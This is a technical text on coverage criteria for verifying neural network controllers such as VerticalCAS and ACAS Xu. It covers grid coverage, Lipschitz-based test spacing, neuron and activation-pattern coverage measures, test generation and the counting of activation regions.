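A grid at least produces a number. In the VerticalCAS coverage study, the researchers divided relative altitude into 100 intervals of 30 feet, each vertical rate into 32 intervals of 200 feet per minute, and time into 60 intervals of one second. With nine previous advisories, the grid has

$$100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000$$

cells. A cell counts as covered once a single record falls inside it, and the criterion requires every cell to be covered. The researchers applied this to 1.97 million records from simulated encounters in their earlier work, which they had not designed for coverage.

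They measured coverage on a reduced version of the full grid. They first merged all the intervals of the intruder's vertical rate into one and all nine previous advisories into one, which left 192,000 cells. Then they removed cells they considered infeasible or non-critical.

| Grid | Cells | Cells with at least one record | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 55,296,000 | at most 58,095 | at most 0.105% |
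| After merging two variables | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing further cells | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The first row follows from the study's other figures. The 1.97 million records could fill at most 3.6% of the full grid, even if each fell in a different cell. They filled far less because the intruder flew level in every scenario, which put all the records in one of the 32 intervals for its vertical rate. So each of the 6,455 merged cells corresponds to at most nine filled cells in the full grid, one for each previous advisory. Merging therefore raised the score at least 32-fold with the same tests.

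The study merged the intruder's vertical rate because it did not vary in the test scenarios. But the declared ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so merging the variable drops exactly the cells that the tests missed. Restricting the ODD to level intruders would be legitimate, but the operator would then have to make sure that the system is never used against any others.

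The study merges cells that differ only in the previous advisory, because the previous advisory keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories, as did Christensen and colleagues, so a merged cell counts as covered even if only one of the nine networks ran there. Merging would be reasonable for a single network that took the previous advisory as a minor input. If each of the 6,455 covered cells was covered under just one previous advisory, the average network was tested in about 717 of its 192,000 cells, or 0.37%.

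The differences between the networks matter for safety. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber and colleagues (2024) checked VerticalCAS networks for eight of the nine previous advisories against level intruders. They proved that the two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with thousands of separate input regions that lead to a near mid-air collision. For example, after an advisory to climb, one network reversed to a descent and caused a near mid-air collision six seconds later. If tests are pooled, a harmless run of a safe network can fill a cell in which an unsafe network has never run. Teuber and colleagues also tried climbing and descending intruders, and found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe against level ones. So both merged variables can determine whether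 a network fails.

### Removing cells by physics and by judgement

Two rules of very different quality reduce the 192,000 cells to 76,416. One is the altitude limit described above, which follows from the aircraft's maximum vertical rate and is sound as long as the intruder flies level. On its own, it removes only about a fifth of the cells.

The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, and on its own it removes half of the cells. The study calls these encounters non-critical, but whether the aircraft keep moving apart depends on the next advisory, which is what is being tested. If the intruder is 200 feet above and the ownship is descending, a mistaken advisory to climb could create a conflict. The study's claim that its reduction discards no safety-relevant combination therefore doesn't hold for this rule, unless someone has already shown that the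 network never gives such an advisory.

The removed cells included 4,454 of the 6,455 covered cells, so coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62%. The researchers say the smaller grid reduces future work because testers have fewer cells left to fill. They also get a list of the empty cells, which testers can turn into new scenarios. This list is probably more useful than the percentage.

The study describes coverage as "necessary but not sufficient for safety", because one record in a cell shows only that a test took place there, not that the network behaves correctly throughout the cell. Coverage is clearly insufficient, but it is necessary only for meeting the study's own completeness criterion. Safety in general doesn't require it, since a mathematical proof can settle a cell that nobody has tested.

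### Covering pairs and covering everything

On the full VerticalCAS grid, pairwise coverage takes at least 6,000 tests, because altitude and time alone have 100 × 60 combinations. A well-designed set need not be much larger and would fill about 0.01% of the cells.

For example, the tests could miss a failure in the network that runs after "do not climb". That network is safe against level intruders, so it can fail only when the intruder is climbing or descending. The failure also needs a suitable relative altitude, because aircraft too far apart cannot collide in the time left. Suppose, for simplicity, that it occurs in one interval of intruder rate and one interval of altitude. The three variables have 9 × 32 × 100 = 28,800 combinations, and 6,000 tests can include at most 21% of them. The tests could miss the failure even with 100% pairwise coverage. One test could combine "do not climb"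 with the dangerous intruder rate at a harmless altitude, and another could combine it with the dangerous altitude and a harmless rate. A third could have the dangerous rate and altitude after a different advisory, and so run a different network.

Requiring more variables in combination closes this gap but takes many more tests. Covering every combination of three variables takes at least 192,000 tests, every combination of four takes at least 6.1 million, and all five take 55.3 million. The number of records alone is a poor guide to which of these levels a test set has reached. The coverage study had ten times as many records as the minimum for three variables, but they were concentrated in the same places, with an average of about 305 records per non-empty merged cell.

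### Testing every permitted input

Even a full grid leaves the inputs between tests unchecked. One solution is to allow only a finite set of inputs and test them all. Christensen and colleagues did this with what they call a Safety Net. The original VerticalCAS table has 4,053,465 grid points for each previous advisory. They ran each of the nine networks on all its grid points and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong, which was 2.23% of points on average. In operation, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one, or the network's answer if not.

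Coverage is then complete, and the combined system agrees with the table at every permitted input. This is a strong result for networks meant to reproduce a table. The remaining risk comes from rounding, because an encounter between grid points receives the advisory for a neighboring state, whereas the original implementations interpolate the scores. Christensen and colleagues say that their guarantee applies only to the grid. Their claim that testing every scenario ensures "accurate outputs across real-world applications" does not follow, because real encounters aren't confined to grid points and the table itself may contain unsafe advice.

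### Bounding the output between tests

If the inputs have to remain continuous, the tester needs a limit on how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant $L$ provides one: moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. If every input $x$ in the input set has some test $t$ within distance $d$, then

$$|u(x) - u(t)| \le L\,\|x - t\| \le Ld.$$

This is a much stronger criterion than filling cells, because it turns the results of finitely many tests into a statement about every input.

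For the small controller, distance here means the larger of the two coordinate differences between two inputs. In the steep corner, the command is $10.5x_1 + 10.5x_2 - 18$, so raising both inputs by 0.01 raises it by 0.21, and $L$ is 21. If the tester wants to conclude that the command never exceeds 1.5 when every test returns at most 1.0, the margin is 0.5, so $d$ can be at most 0.5/21 = 1/42. A test at the center of a square cell with sides of 1/21 is within 1/42 of everything in the cell. The input square is 2 wide, so covering it takes 42 cells along each side, or 42 × 42 = 1,764 tests. The faulty controller fails because the test nearest to the corner, at about (0.976, 0.976), returns a command of 2.5, which is above the limit of 1.0.

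Each test has to be at the center of its cell. If a test can be anywhere in its cell, as in the VerticalCAS study, the farthest input in the cell may be a whole cell width from the test, so reaching the same conclusion takes 84 × 84 = 7,056 tests.

In general, with $n$ inputs that each span a width $w$, and a margin $m$, the number of centered tests is about

$$N = \left(\frac{wL}{2m}\right)^n.$$

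With five inputs and the same spacing, the number of tests is $42^5$, or about 131 million. That may still be feasible. Christensen and colleagues measured about 46 microseconds per VerticalCAS advisory on a workstation processor, and at that speed 131 million evaluations take less than two hours. But if $L$ is ten times as large, the number of tests rises by a factor of 100,000, and the same workstation would take about 19 years. A test that simulates a whole encounter takes far longer than a single evaluation.

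The value of $L$ can matter more than the tests. Deleting the neuron $h_3$ from the small controller lowers $L$ from 21 to 1. Four tests, at $(\pm 0.5, \pm 0.5)$, are then enough to show that no input can produce a command above 1.0, because the highest command they return is 0.5. The faulty controller returns the same four commands, but with $L = 21$ they only show that the command stays below 11. The tests can't distinguish the safe controller from the unsafe one, so the proof depends entirely on $L$, which the tester has to get from the weights.

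A simple way to bound the network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant separately and multiply the results. For the small controller, this gives 2 × 11 = 22, close to the true value, but for deeper networks the product can be far too high. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 19.8 for a heating and cooling controller using multiplication, and 8.3 using a method that accounts for how the layers interact. On a five-input grid, a reduction that large would cut the number of tests by a factor of about 77.

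Estimating $L$ from slopes at sampled inputs is unsafe, because the steepest part may lie between the samples. On the small controller, 200 random inputs all miss the corner triangle about 37% of the time, and the tester would then conclude that $L$ is 1. The estimate is wrong in exactly the cases where the tests also miss the fault.

Advisories jump from one option to another, so they have no useful Lipschitz constant, but the scores used to choose them do. If each score has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the best score at a test point is better than every other by more than $2Ld$, the advisory stays the same everywhere within distance $d$ of that point. This margin shrinks to zero near a boundary between two advisories, where no finite test spacing is dense enough, so the requirement has to accept either advisory there.

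### Certified approximations of predictive controllers

Alsmeier and colleagues use the same argument to bound the difference between a network and the predictive controller it imitates. Take any state and the nearest training point, at distance $d$. Between the two, the original controller's output changes by at most $L_{\text{MPC}}\,d$ and the network's by at most $L_{\text{NN}}\,d$, and at the training point itself the two controllers differ by at most a known error $\epsilon_D$. The total difference is therefore at most

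$$(L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,d + \epsilon_D.$$

They design the predictive controller to tolerate an error of this size, so that its safety and stability guarantees carry over to the network.

For the reactor, the permitted error was 0.05 in total and 0.01 at the training points. With constants of 3.1531 for the original controller and 3.5 for the network, every state had to be within 0.0060 of a training point, which took 6,417,883 points in four dimensions. A second example, a drone moving vertically, has only two dimensions but needed 1,231,052 points because the constants were larger and the ranges much wider. In 16,000 evaluations on new reactor trajectories, the largest error was 0.00086, about a 58th of the permitted 0.05. The number of training points is large because a worst-case bound has to allow for much more error than typical trajectories show.

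The reactor result is not a complete proof, because the example does not fully establish the conditions under which the method is sound. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's constant during training and computed an upper bound on it from the layers, so that bound is reliable. But they estimated the original controller's constant from slopes at 10,000 sampled states, which could miss a steeper part. Their theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth piece of the original controller, and they acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

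The distance $d$ is just as easy to get wrong. Ziadi and colleagues use a Lipschitz argument over a state with 84 variables to certify that their controller keeps eight building zones between 20 and 26 °C. For $d$, they use the largest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbor in the data. This radius measures only how close the data points are to one another, so it does not guarantee a data point near every state, although they write that it does. For example, eight tests on the small controller, placed in pairs 0.01 apart around the four points $(\pm 0.5, \pm 0.5)$, would give a radius of 0.01, even though the corner at (1, 1) is about 0.5 from the nearest test.

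The reported radius for the building's zone temperatures is 0.0107 °C. Covering every combination of eight temperatures that closely would take at least $4 \times 10^{19}$ data points, but a simulated year of ten-minute steps has 52,560. The certificate therefore does not establish safety over the stated temperature range. To obtain a valid $d$, the tester has to find the point in the input set that is farthest from its nearest test, or place the tests on a grid whose spacing limits that distance.

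## Choosing and computing an activation coverage measure

Two test sets can fill the input set equally well and still exercise very different parts of a network, because the boundaries between its formulas don't follow a grid. Activation coverage measures look at the neurons instead. Almost all of them are fractions of the same form:

$$C(T) = \frac{\text{number of items that the test set } T \text{ covers}}{\text{number of items on the list}}$$

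The measures differ in which items they list for tests to cover. Running a test already produces every neuron's output, so counting the covered items usually takes little extra computation. Determining whether any permitted input could cover a given item is often much harder.

### Neuron coverage and the single test

The simplest list has one item per hidden neuron. If $v_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, $N$ is the set of hidden neurons and $t$ is a threshold, then neuron coverage is

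$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : v_n(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Pei and colleagues, who introduced the measure, print its formula with "for all" tests instead of "for at least one". *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) repeats this version. With "for all", adding a test could never raise the score. The wording must be a slip, because Pei and colleagues write elsewhere that one input above the threshold is enough.

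With a threshold of zero, a single test gives the small controller full neuron coverage. At (0.92, 0.92), the three weighted sums are 0.92, 0.92 and 0.04, so all three neurons are active. The command is

$$u = 0.5(0.92) + 0.5(0.92) + 10(0.04) = 1.32,$$

which is below the limit of 1.5. Neuron coverage is 100% and the test passes, but the controller still outputs 3 at (1, 1). The same test gives a region coverage of only 20%, since it reaches one region out of five.

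Larger networks show the same weakness. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues measured neuron coverage on ten networks that recognise handwritten digits. Images of the digit zero alone gave more than 90% coverage on every network.

Raising the threshold makes the measure stricter, but the effect is hard for the tester to control. In the corner triangle, the command equals $0.9 + 10.5h_3$, so it exceeds the limit once $h_3$ is above about 0.057. With a threshold of 0.1, any test that covers $h_3$ produces a command above 1.95 and exposes the fault. With a threshold of 0.25, no test can cover $h_3$ because its highest output is 0.2, so the score can't exceed 67%. A tester who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to pick 0.1.

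Where layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1 before applying their threshold of 0.75. In the small controller, the output of $h_3$, the neuron that causes the fault, is never higher than that of either other neuron. Rescaling would therefore always set it to 0, and $h_3$ could never count as covered.

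In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) show that changing the threshold can greatly change neuron coverage even when the tests stay the same. On LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, coverage fell from 100% to 23.81% when they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75. On ResNet20, a larger image network, it fell from 99.16% at a threshold of 0.5 to 13.99% at 0.75.

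### Measures based on a neuron's range of outputs

DeepGauge (Ma et al., 2018) is a set of measures based on how strongly each neuron responds. For most of these measures, the tester first runs the network on the training data and records each neuron's lowest and highest output, $low_n$ and $high_n$.

| Measure | One item to cover | A test $x$ covers it when | Items in one ACAS Xu network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
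| Neuron coverage | A neuron | $v_n(x) > t$ | 300 |
| k-multisection coverage | One of $k$ equal sections of a neuron's training range | $v_n(x)$ falls in that section | $300k$ |
| Boundary coverage | One end of a neuron's training range | $v_n(x) < low_n$, or $v_n(x) > high_n$ for the upper end | 600 |
| Strong-activation coverage | The upper end only | $v_n(x) > high_n$ | 300 |
| Top-k coverage | A neuron | $v_n(x)$ is among the $k$ largest outputs in its layer | 300 |

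All five need just one run of the network per test.

In k-multisection coverage, a test lands in at most one section per neuron, so a single test scores at most 10% with $k = 10$ and 0.1% with $k = 1{,}000$. Usman and colleagues report that coverage on LeNet-1 fell from 95.0% to 60.23% when $k$ rose from 10 to 1,000. The score also depends on whether sections or neurons are counted. Usman and colleagues count sections, but Sun and colleagues count a neuron only once tests have filled all of its sections, so any single test would score zero for $k$ of 2 or more.

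The training data also affect the result. If they include inputs near (1, 1), the recorded range of $h_3$ runs from 0 to about 0.2. Filling all ten sections then requires tests that raise $h_3$ well above 0.057, and these expose the fault. But if the largest input sum in the training data is 1.84, the range stops at 0.04, and tests can fill every section without producing a command above 1.32. This is a serious weakness, because a network is probably most likely to be wrong where it had no training data.

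Boundary and strong-activation coverage increase when tests push neuron activations beyond the recorded ranges. Usman and colleagues found very low scores on standard test sets, from 0.58% to 5.55% for boundary coverage, and attribute them to the similarity between the test and training data. A tester can raise these scores without adding tests by recording the ranges on fewer training examples, since narrower ranges are easier to exceed.

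Boundary coverage also has a problem with ReLU neurons, whose outputs can't go below zero. If a neuron's output was zero for any training input, no test can produce an output below its training minimum, so its lower boundary can't be covered. If this is true of every neuron, the score can't exceed 50%. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by measuring coverage on the weighted sum before the ReLU.

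Top-k coverage depends heavily on $k$. Each ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons, so with $k = 50$ any single test achieves 100% coverage. With $k = 1$, an important neuron may never have the largest output in its layer. In the small controller, $h_3$ never has the largest output except in a tie at zero.

### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Each coverage item is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and covering it takes two tests. From one test to the other, a neuron can either switch between active and inactive or change its value by an amount the tester defines as significant.

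| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign | Switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | Changes value without switching |

In all four, the other neurons in the condition's layer must not switch. If $s_n(x)$ is 1 when neuron $n$ is active and 0 when it is inactive, then tests $x$ and $x'$ give sign-sign coverage of the pair $(i, j)$ when

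$$s_i(x) \ne s_i(x'), \quad s_j(x) \ne s_j(x'), \quad s_h(x) = s_h(x') \text{ for every other } h \text{ in } i\text{'s layer}.$$

An ACAS Xu network has 12,750 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, counting those between the last hidden layer and the outputs. Measuring coverage requires comparing tests with each other, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs.

Sun and colleagues say that sign-sign coverage gives evidence that the condition affects the decision independently, as in MC/DC. I don't think the definition supports this, because the other neurons can't switch but their values can change by any amount. In the paper's example, the condition neuron drops from 0.4 to 0 while a neighbor rises from 0 to 2. The decision neuron's sum is twice the condition neuron's output minus seven times the neighbor's, so it goes from 0.8 to −14, and all of the −14 comes from the neighbor.

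The small controller has only one hidden layer, so the command has to serve as the decision. The command is never negative, which rules out a sign change, but sign-value coverage is possible. Sun and colleagues counted a value change as significant if the value at least doubled. Four tests then cover all three pairs:

| Test | Active neurons | Command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | $h_2$ | 0.25 |
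| (0.5, −0.5) | $h_1$ | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | $h_1$, $h_2$ | 0.5 |
| (0.92, 0.92) | $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | 1.32 |

The third test differs from each of the others in exactly one neuron, and the command at least doubles each time. Sign-value coverage is 100% and all four tests pass, but the controller is still unsafe. Requiring a fivefold change wouldn't help, because the tester can always start from an input with a smaller command.

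### Whole layers and whole patterns

Some measures score a layer as a whole. Yuan and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that uses the covariance of the neurons' outputs, which reflects how much each output varies across the tests and how the outputs vary together. The measure has no list of items to cover, and so no 100% to reach. It can rank two test sets but doesn't supply a natural pass mark. Neurons with small outputs can also have little effect on such a score. On the small controller, the variance of $h_3$ can't exceed 0.01, against 0.25 for $h_1$, even though $h_3$ has 20 times the weight of $h_1$ in the command.

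Region coverage uses the complete activation pattern. If $X$ is the input set and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of activation regions that overlap it, then

$$RC(T) = \frac{|\{R \in \mathcal{R} : \text{at least one test in } T \text{ lies in } R \cap X\}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}.$$

The numerator is easy to compute because the tester only has to record each test's pattern and count the distinct ones. The denominator requires counting the regions, which can take a great deal of computation. Sun and colleagues call this measure "safety coverage" and describe the regions as hyper-rectangles, but regions can have other shapes, such as the triangle in the small controller.

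### Which measures imply which

One measure is stronger than another if a score of 100% on the first guarantees 100% on the second. In the longer version of their paper, Sun and colleagues prove most of the relationships below. The two for strong-activation coverage follow directly from the definitions.

| 100% on this measure | guarantees 100% on | provided that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong-activation coverage | Neuron coverage | The threshold is zero |
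| Boundary coverage | Strong-activation coverage | (no condition) |
| k-multisection coverage | Neuron coverage | The threshold is zero, $k$ is at least 2, and every neuron was active for some training input |
| Sign-sign coverage | Neuron coverage | The threshold is zero |
| Sign-value or value-value coverage | k-multisection and strong-activation coverage | The tester defines "significant change" to suit |
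| Value-sign or value-value coverage | Top-k coverage | The tester defines "significant change" to suit |
| Region coverage | Sign-sign coverage between hidden layers | The list leaves out pairs that no two inputs can cover |

The conditions on "significant change" are strict. For example, to get k-multisection coverage from sign-value coverage, the tester must define "significant change" separately for each section. Sun and colleagues used simple ratios in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the scores they report. I added the condition on region coverage because their one-line proof doesn't account for pairs that are impossible to cover.

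Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is the weakest of these measures, apart from top-k coverage, which the table doesn't link to it. No measure is the strongest overall. Region coverage is the strongest of those that use only on/off states, but it doesn't guarantee k-multisection coverage. On the small controller, for example, a test at (0.91, 0.91) completes region coverage with $h_3$ at only 0.02, a tenth of the highest value it can reach.

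These relationships hold only for full scores. A region coverage of 80% isn't necessarily better or worse than a neuron coverage of 95%.

### Generating tests to raise the score

According to Tambon and colleagues, testers generally use coverage criteria to generate new tests step by step, and less often just to measure coverage. The two main approaches to generating these tests are gradient search and concolic testing.

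In gradient search, the tester picks a neuron that no test has activated and moves an existing input in the direction that raises the neuron's output fastest:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + s \nabla v_n(x),$$

where $s$ is the step size. The search repeats this until the output passes the threshold. Pei and colleagues also adjust each step to keep the input realistic, and they add a term that favours inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Such a disagreement suggests that at least one of the networks is wrong, without anyone having to work out the right answer. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so for these neurons the search has to follow the weighted sum instead.

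On the small controller, the step size alone can determine whether the search finds the fault. The sum for $h_3$ rises fastest when both inputs increase equally. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with steps of 0.1 in each input, the search reaches (0.9, 0.9), where the sum is exactly zero, and then (1, 1), where neuron coverage is 100% and the command is 3. With steps of 0.02, it stops at (0.92, 0.92), where coverage is also 100% but the command is 1.32.

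Concolic testing combines concrete runs of the network with symbolic analysis. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* describes the procedure for neuron coverage:

1. Run the existing tests, then choose an uncovered neuron and the test that comes closest to activating it.
2. Keep every neuron in the earlier layers in the same on/off state as in that test, and require the chosen neuron to be active. Later layers don't affect it, so the tester can ignore them.
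3. With the earlier states fixed, these requirements are linear inequalities, like the ones that define an activation region. Solve a linear program to find the input that satisfies them with the smallest change from the original test.
4. Check that the new input is valid and add it to the test set.

For sign-sign coverage, the linear program flips both neurons in the pair and keeps the others in the condition's layer as they were.

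Concolic testing is slower than gradient search but more thorough. Starting from one image of a digit, it reached a neuron coverage of 97.60%, against 81% to 83% for the gradient-based tool that Pei and colleagues built. That tool finished in seconds, while the concolic runs had a time limit of 12 hours.

However, minimizing the change tends to put the new test where it is least useful. From (0.5, 0.5), the closest input that activates $h_3$ is (0.9, 0.9), if a sum of zero counts as active. That point is on the edge of the triangle, where the neuron has no effect yet and the old and new formulas both give the command 0.9. If the tester keeps the same inequalities but maximizes the command, the linear program returns (1, 1), which exposes the fault.

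### Items that no test can cover

Some items are infeasible, meaning that no permitted input can cover them. Suppose the ODD of the small controller limits both inputs to 0.85. The sum for $h_3$ can then be at most $0.85 + 0.85 - 1.8 = -0.1$, so the neuron is never active. A test at (0.5, 0.5) activates the other two neurons, so neuron coverage is 67% if $h_3$ stays on the list and 100% if the tester removes it.

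If a linear program has no solution, this rules out only the on/off pattern that the tester fixed in the earlier layers. The neuron might still switch under a different pattern, so the item isn't necessarily infeasible. Sun and colleagues write that their linear program is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this is true only for the fixed pattern. In the first hidden layer, the lack of a solution does prove that the item is infeasible, because there are no earlier neurons to fix.

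To show that a neuron in a deeper layer can never be active, the tester has to rule out every activation pattern in the earlier layers or prove that the neuron's sum has a negative upper bound over the whole input set. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* states that deciding whether any test set can meet a coverage requirement is NP-complete, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, the program stops after a set amount of work, and any item it has not decided by then remains unresolved.

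How the tester treats these items can change the score considerably. Suppose that tests activate 240 of a network's 300 neurons, and that the tester has proved that 30 of the others cannot be activated but doesn't know whether the last 30 can be.

| Items the tester removes from the list | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 240/300 = 80% |
| Those proved infeasible | 240/270 = 89% |
| Those proved infeasible and those unresolved | 240/240 = 100% |

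Only the second figure is a fair measure of the tests. The first includes neurons that no test can activate, so a network with many of them will score badly whatever the tests, which makes scores hard to compare across networks. The third assumes that a neuron can never be activated if a search failed to activate it.

Published coverage scores often don't show whether the uncovered neurons are infeasible. Usman and colleagues report a neuron coverage of 67.65% for TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway center line from camera images. Its standard test set has 7,386 images, so the remaining third of the neurons may well be infeasible, but the score alone isn't enough to tell. Pei and colleagues report reaching 100% neuron coverage on their image and driving networks in under a minute, but only after leaving out the fully connected layers,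 where some neurons were very hard to activate. The same exclusion would leave nothing to measure in the ACAS Xu networks, which consist entirely of fully connected layers.

### Early results for the MC/DC-style criteria

Sun and colleagues generated tests for their four criteria on the ten digit-recognition networks and looked for adversarial examples, which are pairs of very similar inputs that the network labels differently. The networks had three to five hidden layers and between 152 and 378 hidden neurons, and each was at least 97% accurate.

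| Criterion | Coverage across the ten networks | Share of test pairs that were adversarial examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

The results show that high coverage is achievable on networks about the size of the ACAS Xu ones. The three lowest sign-sign scores all came from networks with five hidden layers, and pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover. Each linear program took less than a second on a laptop. At one second each, trying each of the 12,750 pairs once would take about three and a half hours for one ACAS Xu network, or about a week for all 45.

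Value-sign and value-value coverage were easier to satisfy than their definitions suggest. To save time, Sun and colleagues didn't specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. Without that requirement, two tests that cover one pair also cover every other pair with the same decision neuron.

The adversarial examples are weaker evidence than the coverage scores. The linear programs minimised the change to an image, which favours finding adversarial examples whatever the coverage target. For a controller, a change of advisory between two similar inputs may also be correct, because every controller with discrete advisories has to switch between them somewhere in its input space.

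Because VGG16, an image-recognition network, is so large, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 items and used groups of neurons as conditions. They also tried keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron, which gave similar results on the digit networks. On an ACAS Xu network, this would shorten the list from 12,750 pairs to 2,550, so scores on the two lists aren't comparable.

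### Networks with smooth activations

Some controllers use smooth activation functions such as tanh, whose output rises from −1 to 1, or the sigmoid, whose output rises from 0 to 1. Neurons with these functions have no on/off state, so the network has no activation regions and region coverage is undefined.

Neuron coverage can still be computed for sigmoid and tanh neurons, but the threshold becomes arbitrary. A sigmoid's output is always positive, so with a threshold of zero any single test achieves 100% coverage. For tanh, a threshold of zero separates positive input sums from negative ones, but the function doesn't change its behavior there. It is closest to a straight line around zero and bends most sharply farther away.

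Measures based on output ranges are easier to adapt to tanh networks. A tester can divide the range of tanh into ten sections of width 0.2 without consulting the training data, although small weights may make the outer sections infeasible. Sun and colleagues note that their linear programs don't work with tanh or sigmoid neurons, so they recommend gradient search for these networks. That makes infeasible items harder to identify, because a failed gradient search doesn't prove that an item is infeasible.

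## Counting the activation regions to be covered

To report region coverage as a percentage, an applicant needs to know how many activation regions overlap the input set. For the small controller, the number is five, which a reader can check by hand. For a network with 300 neurons, the estimates that are easy to calculate are far too high, and computing the exact number may take weeks.

### One hidden layer

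The crudest count is $2^N$, the number of activation patterns that $N$ neurons allow in theory. Most of these patterns can't occur in a network with few inputs, because all the neurons depend on those same inputs.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Let $R(n, d)$ be the largest number of regions that $n$ hyperplanes can create with $d$ inputs, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is a flat space with $d - 1$ dimensions, and the other $n - 1$ hyperplanes cut it into at most $R(n-1, d-1)$ pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

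$$R(n, d) = R(n-1, d) + R(n-1, d-1).$$

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and repeating the step from there gives

$$R(n, d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}.$$

The hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The small controller has three such lines: $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1.8$. The first two create four regions. The third crosses both lines, so it passes through three of these regions and splits each in two, for a total of seven. Only five overlap the input square. In the other two, one input is above 1.8 and the other is negative.

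With 50 neurons and five inputs, the sum is 2,369,936. Since $2^{50}$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, at most one pattern in about 475 million can occur. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals $2^n$ and rules out no patterns.

### Bounds for deep networks

Inside one region formed by the earlier layers, each neuron in the next layer again contributes at most one hyperplane. If the network has five inputs, a layer of 50 neurons can therefore split each region into at most 2,369,936 parts. Multiplying over the six layers of an ACAS Xu network gives an upper bound of about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ regions.

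Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this product to Montúfar and prove a tighter bound. They use the fact that if only a few neurons in a layer are active, the layer's output varies in only a few directions, which limits how finely later layers can divide the region. For $L$ layers with $n_1, \ldots, n_L$ neurons, their bound is

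$$\sum_{(j_1, \ldots, j_L)} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l},$$

where each $j_l$ runs from 0 to the smallest of $d$, $n_l$ and the values $n_i - j_i$ for the earlier layers $i$. This helps when some layers are narrow compared with the number of inputs. It makes no difference for ACAS Xu, where $n_i - j_i$ is always at least 45 and the limit of five inputs applies first.

These figures describe the worst case for a given architecture. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 how many regions suitable weights can produce. Their formula, which Serra and colleagues reproduce, gives at least $2.4 \times 10^{31}$ for the ACAS Xu architecture. No proof could therefore bring the worst case down to a useful number, so a realistic figure has to take the weights into account.

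### How many regions a typical network has

Hanin and Rolnick consider networks with random weights in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They prove that in a cube of input space, if the network has at least as many neurons as inputs,

$$\frac{\text{expected number of regions in the cube}}{\text{volume of the cube}} \le \frac{(TN)^d}{d!},$$

where $T$ is a constant that doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons. The theorem has several assumptions:

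- The weights and biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) are random with continuous distributions, and no two connections share a weight.
- The probability density of the biases stays below a fixed limit, even given all the weights and the other biases.
- The slope of each neuron's sum with respect to the input is bounded on average, in all its moments.
- The cube is larger than some minimum size.

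The result is an upper limit on an average over many random networks, so a single network can exceed it. Training could also break the assumptions about biases and slopes. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that the limits are not guaranteed to hold after training. In their experiments, however, the number of regions stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value, even when they trained networks to memorise random labels. They counted regions only along lines and planes through the input space, so the experiments are weaker evidence for a network with five inputs. Doubling $T$ doubles the limit along a line but multiplies it by 32 in five dimensions.

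For the whole input space, they argue heuristically that the average number of regions is at most about $N^d/d!$, whatever the depth. This can be checked for five inputs using later exact counts from Gaines and Bi (2026), who trained small networks on artificial clustering problems and counted all their regions in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. The table compares Gaines and Bi's averages with the heuristic and with the upper bound from multiplying over layers.

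| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Upper bound | $N^5/5!$ | Average number of regions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,885 | 8,738 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 47 million | 280,000 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 330 billion | 2.1 million | 1.78 million |
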